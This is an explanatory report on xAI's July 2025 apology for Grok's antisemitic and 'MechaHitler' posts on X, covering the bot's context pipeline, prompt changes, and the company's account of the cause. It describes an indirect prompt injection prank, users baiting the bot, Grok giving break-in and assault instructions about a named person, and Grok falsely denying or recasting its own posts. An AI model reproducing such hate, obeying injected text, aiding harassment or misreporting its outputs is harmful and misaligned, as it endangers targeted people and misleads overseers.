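# xAI's July 2025 apology for Grok's extremist posts

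## What is Grok, and how does it come to post on X?

Grok is a chatbot from xAI, an American artificial intelligence company that Elon Musk founded in 2023. People can use it privately in an app or on a website. Since March 2025 they have also been able to use it publicly on the social network X, where it replies from its own account, @grok. On 8 July 2025 that account praised Adolf Hitler. Four days later xAI apologised and blamed an update that had brought back old instructions to the bot.

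xAI released the first version of Grok in November 2023, and Musk promoted it as a "maximally truth-seeking" alternative to chatbots he thought too left-wing. In March 2025 xAI bought X Corp., the company behind X, in an all-stock deal, so that one group owned both the bot and the platform it posted on. In February 2026 SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought xAI and made it a subsidiary, which took the name SpaceXAI in July 2026 and SpaceX Super Intelligence, or SpaceXSI, in October. To avoid confusion, this report calls the company xAI, its name when it apologised.

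### From a tag to a public reply

Grok produces text with a language model, a very large network of numbers, called weights, that training has adjusted until the network is good at predicting the next word. X's help page describes Grok as a model that predicts the most likely word or symbol to follow a given sequence. The model writes by predicting a word, adding it to the text, and predicting again. Its training text came mostly from the public internet, according to an FAQ that xAI (2025) published for users of the app. The finished model does not consult that text, and whatever it learned in training is in its weights. Anything else it needs for a particular answer, such as a post from ten minutes ago, has to be in the context, which is everything the model reads before it answers.

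For a public reply, software assembles that context. Suppose someone on X posts a claim about a vaccine, people argue in the replies, and one of them writes "@grok is this true?" Grok can't interpret the question without the posts it refers to, so the software has to include them. It may also add search results. According to X's help page, Grok can decide whether to search public posts and the web. Simon Willison, an independent AI researcher who tests such products, had the impression in February 2025 that Grok 3, then the newest version, searched X for every response.

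Willison had come across a prank by an X user, Fabian Stelzer, who had posted instructions to Grok alongside a nonsense word, "FriedGangliaPartyTrap". After that, when someone asked Grok a question containing the word, it replied with a haiku praising a product Stelzer had chosen. Grok's search had pulled the post into the model's context, and the model had followed the instructions as if the person asking had given them. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. The haiku was harmless, but the trick required only an X account, not access to xAI's systems.

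The context also contains the system prompt, a set of instructions from the operator that the model reads along with the user's message in every conversation. It typically sets the bot's name, tone and answer length, and rules out some kinds of reply. Software can fill in parts of it for each conversation. Willison relays a finding from late 2024 that Grok's system prompt began with the user's name, handle and location.

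A system prompt can give a model information that its training data lacks. In June 2026, US export controls led another developer, Anthropic, to suspend access to its model Claude Fable 5 for nearly three weeks. The model's training data ended before then, but it can answer questions about the suspension because Anthropic included a short notice about it in the system prompt. Willison reproduces that prompt in a collection of system prompts.

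A system prompt is only text, which the model processes together with the thread, the search results and the question. Training makes the model give the operator's instructions special weight, but nothing guarantees that it will follow them. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, said in NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025), "It's not like these language models precisely understand their system prompts". According to Hall, they are still predicting the next word.

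Once the model has written its answer, the software publishes it as an ordinary post under @grok's name. These posts are often shorter than 450 characters, according to *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025).

A company that dislikes what its bot posts can change the model or change what the model reads. Changing the model usually means fine-tuning, which is further training on selected examples. Fine-tuning alters the model's weights, takes data and computing time, and produces a new version that the company ought to test before release. Editing a few lines of the system prompt leaves the weights alone, and the new wording can take effect within minutes. According to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*, two computer scientists told the news site 404 Media that this is how one would change a bot's output very fast and with no regard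 for the effect on the rest of the system. The model reads the new wording with every question it receives, including questions the wording's author never had in mind.

### Who asks @grok, and who sees the answer

In the private app, a conversation has one human author. xAI tells users that they control what they share, and it offers them an "unhinged" style that may be offensive. Someone who gets an offensive answer in that style chose the style, and nobody else need see the answer. On X, the person who tags @grok is often replying to strangers, so the bot has to deal with the strangers' words too. X also has a private option, a button on each post that opens a chat on the user's own screen. But when someone tags the account, anyone can read the reply, and Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) lists the chance of such output going viral as one of the product's distinguishing features.

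In *Asking Grok*, Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026) measured how people use Grok's public account. They sampled its replies minute by minute from 7 March 2025, the day they give for its integration into X, to 28 May. They then matched each reply to the post that prompted it, which left 169,137 pairs. In 79.8% of these, the user tagged Grok in an existing thread; the rest started a new one. The typical request came about five hours after the thread started, and the typical answer followed in 2.68 minutes. Three quarters of the users in the sample made only one request.

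More than half of the sample consisted of requests for information (36.6%) or requests to verify a claim (17.8%). Debate accounted for 12.5%, humour for 9.9%, and attempts to use the bot for harassment for 0.4%. Politics was the most common topic, at 38%, just ahead of entertainment. These shares are approximate because a language model sorted the pairs, and it agreed only fairly well with the two research assistants who checked 500 of them. The harassment figure is especially uncertain and may be too low, because Bobek and colleagues had to drop every pair in which either post could no longer be retrieved, and abusive exchanges are presumably among the most likely to disappear.

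*@GrokSet* (Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues, 2026), a study of 182,707 public threads from March to October 2025, describes Grok as an "authoritative arbiter" that users bring into polarising disputes. In one example, a user asks which of three Nigerian politicians is the most competent and credible, and Grok picks Peter Obi. This use has no close counterpart in a private chat, where there is no opponent or audience. But the description rests on the most frequent topics and a reading of examples, and counts of what users ask for suggest that such disputes account for a minority of use. *Grok in the Wild* (Mei, Wolfe and colleagues) sorted 41,735 interactions from August to November 2025, allowing more than one label for each. About half involved information-seeking and 21.7% fact-checking, while 18.9% were attempts to get support for the user's side of an argument. Arguments were more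 common deep in a thread than at its start. People therefore use @grok mainly to find or check information, but they do so in public threads where others may be arguing.

Few people see a typical Grok reply. In Bobek and colleagues' sample, the median reply had 44 impressions (times X displayed it) and no likes, reposts or replies. Mei and colleagues checked the replies in their sample after 48 hours and found that half had 20 views or fewer, though the posts that began those threads had a median of more than 39,000. The mean was 147 views per reply, which suggests that a few replies got far more views than the rest. Migliarini and colleagues report an average of 38.8 likes per Grok reply, compared with fewer than one in Mei and colleagues' data, most likely because Migliarini and colleagues' collection leans towards busy threads.

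Mei and colleagues counted more than 7.1 million posts calling on @grok in the last week of August 2025, though a marketing video may have raised that week's number. Over the whole period studied, the bot answered about 62% of requests, averaging about 13,000 replies an hour. Nobody could read each reply before it went out, so xAI has to settle the bot's behaviour in advance, through training, instructions and automatic checks. Whatever gets past these is public within minutes, and even if few people see an offensive reply that day, any of them can screenshot and share it.

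### Two earlier changes to Grok's instructions

By July 2025 xAI had already had to explain Grok's behaviour twice that year, and both times it pointed to the system prompt.

The first case came in February, a few days after the release of Grok 3. Users could not yet tag @grok, so it involved chats with the bot rather than public replies. Users asked Grok to name the biggest spreader of misinformation on X and to show its instructions. The instructions included the line "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Igor Babuschkin, xAI's co-founder and chief engineer, confirmed that the line was real. *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Babuschkin said an employee had added it without asking anyone, that this person had come from the rival company OpenAI and had not "fully absorbed xAI's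 culture yet", and that Musk had played no part. xAI removed the line after users pointed it out.

Euronews (2025) confirmed in its own tests that the instruction was gone and that Grok now answered the question with Musk's name. Babuschkin's statement was the only source for who had added the line and why. In an archived chat that Euronews describes, Grok still called Musk "a notable contender" for the title while the instruction was in place, which shows how loosely a system prompt can constrain a model's answers.

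In the second case, which was public, @grok answered all sorts of questions on 14 May 2025 with remarks about an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa, a claim for which there is no good evidence. This lasted a few hours, according to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025). Czopek gives the example of a user who asked whether a baseball pitcher's reported pay was accurate. Grok replied that the genocide claim was "highly debated", cited a song that some regard as a call to kill white farmers, and added that South African courts had rejected the idea. It did not mention baseball. Many of the replies were coherent, and some even undercut the claim, but they appeared regardless of what users had asked. One would expect this if somebody had put an instruction about one subject into text that the model reads before every answer.

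xAI's explanation, which VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* reproduces, was that at about 3:15 in the morning, Pacific time, someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt of the response bot on X. The change directed Grok to give a particular response on a political topic, against company policy, and it had got around the existing review process. As VentureBeat pointed out, xAI did not say who had done it, what the new wording was or how it had slipped through. Grok itself supplied some wording when the social scientist Zeynep Tufekci asked, but Platformer rightly warned against relying on it, since chatbots readily invent such things.

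Within days Grok also cast doubt on the Holocaust. Asked how many Jews Nazi Germany murdered, it replied that it was "skeptical" of the figure of six million because "numbers can be manipulated for political narratives", though it called the scale of the tragedy undeniable. xAI blamed the same unauthorised change, according to *xAI blames unnamed, unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing "white genocide" into conversations*. This is plausible, because the wording about South Africa that Tufekci obtained reportedly also told Grok to be sceptical of mainstream narratives in general. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) suggests that Grok applied this instruction to the Holocaust without anyone intending it to. But that explanation depends on text that came from Grok, and only xAI could confirm it. By 21 May Grok was again using mainstream academic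 sources to answer questions on both subjects.

xAI made three promises after the May incident. It would add checks so that employees could not change the prompt without review, it would set up a team to watch Grok's answers around the clock, and it would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a website where programmers share code and can see each edit to it. The last of these was the easiest for outsiders to hold the company to. xAI created a public repository there, grok-prompts, which it describes as holding the prompts for "our Grok chat assistant and the @grok bot on X". Until then, people who wanted to know Grok's instructions had to ask Grok. Now they could read them and comment on each change, so long as xAI had remembered to copy it across: by Willison's account the company updated the repository by hand, and in July some of the instructions that mattered most were not in it.

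## What did Grok post in July 2025, and when?

xAI rewrote Grok's published instructions on Sunday 6 July 2025. Two days earlier Musk had told X users to expect a change. "We have improved @Grok significantly", he wrote, and they should notice a difference when they asked it questions. He did not say what the improvement was.

*Why xAI's Grok Went Rogue* (Saeedy, 2025) reports that the prompts on GitHub were now completely different. xAI had added instructions that Grok's answers "should not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", so long as the claims were well substantiated, and that the model should "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased". *No, Grok, No*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a user who noticed that xAI had also removed lines telling Grok to be careful with X posts and web search results.

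Most reports date this edit to Sunday 6 July. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt*, gives Monday 7 July, citing Lucas Hansen, a programmer who co-founded the non-profit CivAI. But NBC News' *Grok, Elon Musk's AI chatbot, seems to get right-wing update* (2025), published that Monday, describes the changes as made within the past day, so Sunday looks right. This is only the date the edit was made public, and Grok may have been using the new text for some time before then.

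### The replies about "Jewish executives"

The first antisemitic replies to attract attention came that same weekend, in a thread about films. A user had posted that "Enjoying movies/cinema becomes almost impossible once you know." Another tagged @grok and asked what there was to know. This was very vague, as MobileSyrup (2025) points out, and neither post mentioned race or politics, but Grok answered with a list of complaints about Hollywood, including "anti-white stereotypes, forced diversity, or historical revisionism". When a third user asked whether this was true, Grok said yes.

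Grok was then asked a leading question, whether there was "a particular group that runs Hollywood that injects these subversive themes" (Gizmodo, 2025). It said yes, claiming that "Jewish executives" had founded the major studios and still dominated their leadership. It added that critics linked this "overrepresentation" to progressive content. Asked what the group hoped to achieve, Grok offered two theories, one that Jewish studio heads had promoted such themes to help Jews assimilate and the other that they were deliberately subverting the culture.

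The reply is antisemitic because it treats the films as the work of Jews acting as a group with an agenda, though Jewish immigrants did found several of the big studios. thezvi concedes that someone determined to defend the reply could argue that Grok was only passing on what "critics" say. But NBC News quotes an earlier answer in which Grok credited Jews with an integral part in building the industry and then warned that claims of Jewish control "are tied to antisemitic myths". After the update, when a user asked about white men dominating Hollywood, Grok brought up Jewish executives again. It also rejected the charge of antisemitism, saying that it was stating verifiable facts.

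The date of these replies matters because xAI later blamed an update that it made late on Monday 7 July. Reports disagree by a day. Axios' *Musk breaks silence on Grok's Nazi bender* (2025) dates the "Jewish executives" reply to Saturday 5 July, and *Inside Elon Musk’s Grok* (Berkowitz, 2025) dates the first answer in the thread to Saturday. Wired's *Grok Is Spewing Antisemitic Garbage on X* (2025) says Sunday, and the posts embedded in Gizmodo's and MobileSyrup's articles are dated 6 July. Both dates could be right, because a post made on Saturday evening in California is already dated Sunday in Europe. A thread that ran through the night of 5 to 6 July would fit all of these reports.

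Grok posted its replies about "Jewish execs" no later than 7:56 on Sunday evening, California time. *Did You Try ‘Improved’ Grok?* (Amin, 2025) reported them at that time, which was 8:26 on Monday morning in India. The Algemeiner's *Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot Promoted Antisemitic Conspiracy Trope After New Upgrade* also mentions that Gizmodo had covered the thread on Sunday. The replies therefore came at least 27 hours before the update that xAI blamed.

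It is harder to say whether they also came before the "politically incorrect" line, because none of these reports gives the hour when xAI uploaded the new prompts. That weekend, Grok told a user that electing more Democrats would be "detrimental", and another user objected that the published prompts had not changed. At least some of the new behaviour therefore seems to have started before the new text appeared on GitHub.

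### The "Cindy Steinberg" exchange

The update went live at about 11 pm Pacific time on 7 July, according to xAI's *Update on where has @grok been* (2025). The company says it saw undesired replies "on the morning of July 8". The worst of them probably became widely known some hours after the update, because Quiroz-Gutierrez's report on complaints about Grok's politics, published at 7:53 that morning, Pacific time, did not mention Hitler.

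The trouble that day began with a fake X account in the name of Cindy Steinberg. After flash floods in central Texas on 4 July killed more than 100 people, including many children at a Christian summer camp, the account celebrated the deaths, writing that "white kids are just future fascists". Tufekci, in *‘Garbage in, garbage out’ behind AI’s Nazi meltdown*, describes the account as a fake designed to stir outrage. Fox Business' *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, goes on antisemitic tirade* attributes it to antisemites who invented a Jewish woman to make people hate Jews.

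On Tuesday 8 July a user showed Grok a screenshot from a TikTok video of a woman in military fatigues and asked who she was. Grok named her as Cindy Steinberg and tagged the X account. It called her a radical leftist and accused her of "gleefully celebrating" the drowning of white children. The account's posts were real, but Steinberg was an invented person, and the woman in the screenshot had nothing to do with the posts. NPR found what appears to be the same video posted on TikTok in 2021, and the name tag on the woman's uniform showed a different name.

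Then it added a comment on the name: "and that surname? Every damn time, as they say."

On the far right, "every damn time" is a stock response to news that someone with a Jewish surname has done something objectionable. It implies that the culprit is always Jewish. According to Wired, neo-Nazis have used the phrase to harass Jewish people online. Because it doesn't contain the word "Jew", people who use it can deny the meaning, but anyone who knows the meme understands it. Talk of "noticing" works the same way, according to the Blue Square Alliance, an American group that campaigns against antisemitism.

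When users asked about the remark, Grok did not deny its meaning. In a reply that CBS News reproduces, it called the remark "a cheeky nod to the pattern-noticing meme", referring to the claim that people with names like Steinberg, "often Jewish", kept turning up in extreme left-wing activism. Mediaite's *Elon Musk’s Grok Gets Extremely Anti-Semitic After Latest Update* reports that in another reply Grok listed more surnames of the same "type", including Shapiro, Goldstein and Cohen.

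Newser's *Musk's Chatbot Begins Calling Itself 'MechaHitler'*, which summarises reports in Rolling Stone and the Guardian, suggests that Grok's remark drew on the antisemitic abuse other users were directing at the Steinberg account. That is plausible, but only xAI could check what text the model had processed before it wrote the remark.

The far right soon noticed. Andrew Torba, the founder of Gab, a social network popular with extremists, posted that "Incredible things are happening". NPR reports that a user commenting on his post asked Grok which 20th-century historical figure would be "best suited to deal with this problem". The question didn't mention Jews or Hitler, but in that setting it was clearly a leading one. Grok replied that to deal with "such vile anti-white hate" it would choose "Adolf Hitler, no question", because he would "spot the pattern and handle it decisively, every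 damn time".

Grok's posts got worse when users asked follow-up questions. Grok repeated that Hitler "would've called it out and crushed it". When a user objected to the posts, it answered that if this made it "literally Hitler", then "pass the mustache". According to Fox Business, it also said that people with "certain surnames" should be rounded up and stripped of their rights.

After xAI deleted the reply naming Hitler, Grok called it "an unacceptable error from an earlier model iteration" and condemned Nazism. No evidence supports the claim about an earlier model. Elsewhere, Grok called the same reply a sarcastic jab at a troll, according to Engadget's *Grok sure seems antisemitic after its recent update*. CBS News found that Grok wrote several times that it had misidentified the woman, then returned to antisemitic remarks about Steinberg, sometimes in the same conversation.

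### "MechaHitler"

Mecha-Hitler is a villain in the 1992 video game *Wolfenstein 3D*, where Hitler wears a robotic suit of armour. Grok cited the game as its source in some posts and later called its use of the name "pure satire".

At least one of the best-known examples was prompted by a user. According to thezvi, Grok had a choice between "MechaHitler" and "Gigajew" and chose the first, boasting that it was "engineered for maximum based output". ("Based" is internet slang for holding an opinion, usually a right-wing one, without caring who objects.) thezvi quotes Anna Salamon, who thought it unfair to describe this as Grok "proclaiming itself MechaHitler". thezvi calls the description a stretch, "but only a bit", because Grok could have chosen the other name or refused, and nobody had asked it to boast.

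By Tuesday evening, Eastern time, Wired was reporting that Grok had repeatedly called itself MechaHitler, and Tufekci quotes a post announcing "MechaHitler mode activated". It isn't clear which of these posts came first. If the one with the forced choice did, it may have influenced the later ones, because users were sharing screenshots of Grok's posts and asking Grok about them, so Grok could read its own earlier words as part of the thread.

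Other posts that day were cruder. Engadget lists "Heil Hitler", text versions of a Nazi salute, and the number 88, which neo-Nazis use as code for "Heil Hitler" because H is the eighth letter of the alphabet. When a user asked for a joke about the Holocaust being "old news", Grok compared Israel to a "clingy ex". NPR reports that neo-Nazi accounts goaded Grok into recommending a second Holocaust.

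### Insults in other languages, and the posts about Will Stancil

Grok also abused people other than Jews, and in languages other than English. It called Polish Prime Minister Donald Tusk a traitor who had sold Poland to Germany and the European Union, and insulted his wife, all in obscene Polish. It also attacked Tusk's opponents, including Jarosław Kaczyński, who leads the right-wing party Law and Justice, and commented on Pope John Paul II. Since it abused both camps, its targets probably depended a good deal on who was asking. In Turkey, it gave users vulgar replies about President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, his late mother and Mustafa Kemal Atatürk, the founder of the republic, and a court ordered a block. When the update went live in California, it was 8 am on Tuesday 8 July in Warsaw and 9 am in Ankara, so posts from that working day in either country fall within the hours when the update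 was active.

Grok also posted what amounted to threats against a private person, Will Stancil. Stancil is a lawyer in Minnesota who once ran for local office as a Democrat and often argues with political opponents on X. On Tuesday, a user asked @grok for detailed instructions for breaking into his house. According to Saeedy, Grok replied with a list of tools and an estimate of when Stancil would be asleep, citing the times of his posts over the previous 30 days. Grok also answered when the same user asked how to sexually assault him.

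Others joined in. Stancil told Saeedy that Grok had written "hundreds and hundreds" of posts about breaking into his home, raping him and disposing of his body. The Minnesota Star Tribune, also citing Stancil, reports that hundreds of users asked for such material. Nobody seems to have checked either number, but there is little doubt that people who disliked Stancil asked for the posts in public, under their usernames, and that Grok complied.

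Stancil asked Grok what had changed. It replied that "Elon's recent tweaks dialed back the woke filters", and it gave other users almost the same answer. Wired notes that a language model can't diagnose itself this way, though many people took the answer as a confession. Musk had announced an improvement four days earlier, and X was full of posts speculating about it, so Grok could have produced that sentence whether or not it was true.

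### Deletions, pictures and silence

xAI began deleting posts on Tuesday, while Grok was still writing new ones. It did not get them all at once. The "pass the mustache" reply was still up when Wired published its report, even though the first reply about Steinberg had gone.

xAI says it disabled @grok at about 3:13 pm Pacific time, a little over 16 hours after the update. That was 6:13 pm in New York, so reports that Grok went quiet on Tuesday "afternoon" or "evening" are both consistent with xAI's account. For users, the shutdown was gradual. The account stopped giving text answers and replied only with pictures, and later, according to NPR, the pictures stopped too. By 4:30 pm Pacific time, the account had posted a statement from xAI saying that the company was removing "inappropriate posts" and had acted to ban hate speech before Grok posts on X. That night, xAI also deleted the "politically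 incorrect" line from the published prompt, according to the GitHub logs.

On Wednesday 9 July, Linda Yaccarino resigned as chief executive of X without giving a reason, and Musk wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". That night he presented the next version, Grok 4.

### How far can one trust the screenshots?

The main posts attributed to Grok on 8 July are genuine. Much of the evidence for that day consists of screenshots of posts that no longer exist (PolitiFact, 2025), and screenshots are easy to fake. But reporters saw some of these posts while they were still on X, several outlets reproduced the same wording, and xAI never disputed that its bot had written them.

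Grok's statements about its own posts are unreliable, whether it confirms or denies them. Spitfire News' *Now Grok is lying about its own posts* reports that early on Sunday 6 July, a user asked about Musk's contacts with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, and @grok answered in the first person, as if it were Musk. When a screenshot of the reply spread, Grok said the image had been manipulated. After users produced more proof, it apologised for a "phrasing error". After 8 July it made similar denials on a larger scale, telling users that the antisemitic posts had never happened (The Intercept, 2025).

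Even genuine screenshots give a skewed picture because people share the most shocking answers they can find. A language model does not always answer the same question the same way. That weekend, for example, Grok told one user that Trump's cuts to the weather service had contributed to the deaths in Texas and told another, on the same day, that they probably had not. Someone who wants an outrageous reply can keep asking until one comes and post only that. The screenshots therefore show what Grok could be prompted to write on 8 July, but they are weak evidence of what a typical user got.

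Selection can't explain the whole episode, though, because users had been able to bait @grok since March. The worst replies reported before July, about South Africa and the Holocaust in May, were much milder and also followed a change to the prompt. If users were trying equally hard in June and July, the difference came from a change in the bot.

A screenshot may also leave out part of the input. thezvi warns that messages to Grok can contain invisible instructions, either in characters that don't show up on a screen or in words encoded in a picture. A reply that looks spontaneous might therefore be following instructions that only the person who wrote them knew about. This is hard to rule out for any single post, but it is a weak explanation for the whole day. Dozens or hundreds of people would have had to use the same trick, in several languages, and xAI, which could read the full context,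 blamed the instructions it had given Grok.

A claim that Grok was praising Hitler and blaming Jews "unprompted" spread with the screenshots. PinkNews' *Musk's AI firm forced to delete chatbot posts* (2025) reproduces a post making this claim by an X account called AF Post. The claim is wrong about the best-known reply, which answered a user who had asked which historical figure should deal with the "problem". Users also asked for the posts about Stancil, the Holocaust joke and the choice of names.

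As far as the reports show, the user asked who the woman was, and Grok added the remark about her surname. Its first answer about Hollywood was nearly as gratuitous. Engadget also found Grok bringing up Steinberg in other posts and writing "88", both without being asked. The "88" came in the thread with "Heil Hitler" and the Holocaust joke, so the context was already full of Nazi material. "Unprompted" can mean that the user didn't ask for hatred, or that the model's input contained none. Several posts meet the first definition, but without the full context, nobody outside xAI can say whether any meets the second.

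Neither xAI nor anyone else seems to have published a total count of Grok's extremist posts. Aaron Reichlin-Melnick, a senior fellow at the American Immigration Council, searched Grok's account for "every damn time" and reported "HUNDREDS" of replies to posts with antisemitic content, according to Common Dreams. Members of Congress told Musk in the U.S. Senate's *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025) that Grok had repeated a neo-Nazi trope, presumably the same phrase, more than 100 times in an hour. Mei and colleagues found that later in 2025, @grok posted an average of about 13,000 replies an hour. If the rate was similar in July, about one reply in 130 contained the phrase during that hour. This rough guess leaves out every other kind of abuse, but it suggests that even at its worst the account was mostly answering ordinary questions in an ordinary way.

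The private Grok app seems to have been unaffected. On 9 July thezvi wrote that, by all reports, only the public Grok had gone wrong, and xAI later said that no other service using its models was affected. Neither statement rests on a published test, and other people can't see private chats to report them. Still, people were hunting for offensive answers that week, and anyone who got one in the app could have posted a screenshot. Hardly any seem to have surfaced, which is decent evidence that the problem came from something specific to the public account, such as its instructions or the posts it was reading.

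## What did xAI say and apologise for?

xAI's first public response, the @grok post of Tuesday 8 July, contained no apology. The company wrote that it was "actively working to remove the inappropriate posts", according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk's xAI Working to Remove Grok's 'Inappropriate' Posts* (2025). It added that it had "taken action to ban hate speech before Grok posts on X".

To stop a bot from posting hate speech, a company would normally add a filter, which is software that reads each of the language model's drafts and blocks the hateful ones before they reach the platform. The Decoder's *Elon Musk blames "user prompts" for Grok's wave of anti-Semitic posts* points out that xAI did not explain what it had done. xAI may have been referring to something simpler, since it switched off @grok's text replies that same afternoon. It did not mention a filter when it listed its remedies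 later in the week.

In the rest of the post, which Axios reproduces, xAI said it was "training only truth-seeking" and that X's users helped it to "update the model where training could be improved". This reads like boilerplate, and whoever wrote it may not yet have known the cause. Still, xAI was treating the problem as a fault in the model's training, and by the end of the week it was saying that the model had nothing to do with the problem.

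### "Too eager to please"

One of Musk's brief early remarks, "Never a dull moment on this platform", alluded to Grok's new behaviour, according to JNS's *Musk's xAI apologizes after Grok posts antisemitic, violent content*. On Wednesday 9 July, Musk told a user on X that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and "too eager to please and be manipulated, essentially", and that xAI was dealing with the problem.

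Musk later blamed "a system prompt regression" that had let people manipulate Grok into "saying crazy things", as PC Gamer's *Elon Musk claims Grok was 'manipulated' into praising Hitler* reports. Programmers call it a regression when a change to software breaks something that used to work. Musk was therefore conceding that something had gone wrong at xAI, though he still said users had manipulated Grok. Manipulation is a fair description of what led to the replies about Stancil, but a poor one for the remark about the surname Steinberg, which Grok added unasked.

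### The thread of 12 July

xAI published its apology late on Friday 11 July in California, when it was already Saturday 12 July further east, so reports give both dates. It took the form of a thread, a series of linked posts, from the @grok account. KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025) reproduces the opening post, which contains the apology itself: "we deeply apologize for the horrific behavior that many experienced."

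The choice of account caused some confusion about who was apologising. By the time Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) appeared, the chatbot was answering users from @grok again and had told one of them that MechaHitler was "a bug-induced nightmare we've exterminated". KOST 103.5 and The Blaze's *Grok issues a formal apology* attributed the apology to the chatbot. Most outlets treated it as a statement by xAI, and Maginative (2025) added a postscript saying that it appeared to be official and not AI-generated.

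There are good reasons to agree. The thread was a free-standing announcement, whereas the bot normally posts when somebody tags it. It also gave the time of a software update and described experiments inside the company. Grok could have made up those details, but xAI also promised in the thread to publish a new system prompt, and then did so.

xAI's central claim was that the posts resulted from a change to "a code path upstream of the @grok bot", meaning software that prepares the language model's input. It described the cause as "independent of the underlying language model", so by its account the model's weights were the same on 8 July as before and only the input text had changed. This distinction mattered commercially because xAI had just launched Grok 4, and a fault in the prompt of one bot on X is much less worrying to customers than a fault in the model.

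xAI counts the update's 16 hours up to the moment it turned @grok off, and does not say how much longer it needed to find the cause.

During those hours, the company said, "deprecated code" had made the bot "susceptible to existing X user posts", including posts with extremist views. Deprecated code is code that its developers have marked as outdated but not yet deleted, so the word implies that xAI had written these instructions for an earlier version of the bot and since stopped using them. The Brussels Times' *Elon Musk's AI company apologises for 'Hitler' messages sent by Grok model* misses this by describing them as new. xAI did not say when @grok had last run on the instructions or why the company had retired them. That history matters because, if the bot had once used the same instructions in public without praising Hitler, something else must have been different in July.

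### The restored instructions

xAI said the update had unintentionally appended a set of old instructions to the model's other input. The company published all eleven. Several harmless ones told Grok to reply in the language of the post, leave out links, admit when it was guessing and not promise users that it would do things for them. Others gave it a personality, describing it as a "maximally based and truth seeking AI" that could make jokes where appropriate, was "extremely skeptical" and did not "blindly defer to mainstream authority or media". Grok also had to mention any news or backstory related to the post and avoid "stating the obvious or simple reactions".

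xAI ran what it called "multiple ablations and experiments" to find out which lines of Grok's instructions had caused the extremist posts. An ablation removes a single component, in this case one line, and runs the system again on the same input to see whether its behaviour changes. If Grok stops praising Hitler when a line is removed and starts again when it is restored, that line is probably part of the cause.

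xAI named three lines. One told Grok "You tell it like it is", and went on: "you are not afraid to offend people who are politically correct." Another read "Understand the tone, context and language of the post. Reflect that in your response." The last was "Reply to the post just like a human, keep it engaging", followed by a request not to repeat information that the post already contained.

The three lines do not include "maximally based", the phrase The Blaze put in its headline. xAI did not rank the three, so there is no particular support for the emphasis that Gizmodo's *The Day Grok Tried to Be Human* puts on the line about replying like a human, which it calls "a Trojan horse".

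xAI said these lines led Grok to "ignore its core values in certain circumstances" in order to be engaging, and to reinforce any leanings users had already expressed in a thread, including hate speech. It said they also made Grok match the tone of earlier posts when it should have answered responsibly or refused. xAI blamed this last effect on an instruction to "follow the tone and context" of the user. No line on its list contains those words, so this is presumably a loose quotation of the line about reflecting the tone of the post.

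xAI's explanation is more specific than companies usually give for such failures, and outsiders can try the three lines on other models. But they can't check xAI's ablations, because the company published no figures, such as how many posts it had tested or how often Grok still produced extremist replies with each line removed. xAI also called the three lines "the main culprits", so there may have been lesser ones.

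### What xAI promised to do

In the opening post, xAI said that it had removed the deprecated code and "refactored the entire system to prevent further abuse". Refactoring means reorganising code without changing what it is meant to do. The aim was presumably to make sure that no forgotten instructions could still reach the model. xAI had about three and a half days to do this between the shutdown and the apology. That is a short time to refactor an entire system, but nobody outside the company knows how large the system is.

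Later in the thread, xAI said it had tested the repaired bot by simulating the posts and threads that had triggered its extremist output. It said it had also added "observability systems" (tools for monitoring software as it runs) and extra "pre-release processes", but gave no details of either.

The remaining promise, and the only one the public could check, was to put @grok's new system prompt on GitHub. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* reports that the new prompt told Grok to assume that subjective views from the media "and X users", whose posts had influenced it, were biased. If a user worded a political question to force a partisan answer, Grok could ignore that restriction. The prompt also included a version of the "politically incorrect" line that xAI had deleted on the night of 8 July, but now required such claims to have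 "empirical evidence, rather than anecdotal claims".

None of this covered Grok 4 in the private app, for which xAI announced separate prompt changes on 15 July, as Willison (2025) records.

### Who gets the apology, and for what?

xAI apologised to the "many" who had "experienced" the behaviour, without saying who they were. Jews do not come up anywhere in the thread, and neither do antisemitism, Hitler or the Holocaust. xAI does use the terms "hate speech" and "extremist views", but it applies them to what users had posted. When it describes the content of Grok's own replies, the term is "unethical or controversial opinions". This is weaker than the language of 8 July, when the company had at least promised to stop hate speech by Grok.

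The thread also named none of the people Grok had targeted. Grok had posted instructions for breaking into Stancil's house and insulted Polish and Turkish politicians. According to JNS, it had also responded with antisemitic rhymes to a photo of eight Jewish men, including the commentator Ben Shapiro and the congressman Jerry Nadler. The Blaze also counts Linda Yaccarino, who had just resigned as head of X, among the targets. Leaving out names is partly defensible, since the thread is mostly a technical post-mortem and a list of victims would have been long and certain to omit somebody. But xAI could easily have included a sentence about antisemitism.

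xAI accepted responsibility for the cause in July, blaming its own update and publishing the instructions. In May, it had blamed an unauthorised change by someone it did not name.

xAI still placed some of the blame on users. It wrote that it had disabled @grok because of "increased abusive usage", that it had rebuilt the system to prevent "further abuse", and that it was grateful to those who had helped to identify "the abuse of @grok functionality". In all three phrases, the abuse is something users did to the bot. Many users had goaded Grok, and xAI had reason to say so, but the emphasis is odd in an apology because most of the people Grok's posts attacked had not goaded it.

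xAI did not say who had made the update, what it was for, or whether anyone had reviewed it. Nor did it say how many posts were affected, although it was the one party that could have counted them.

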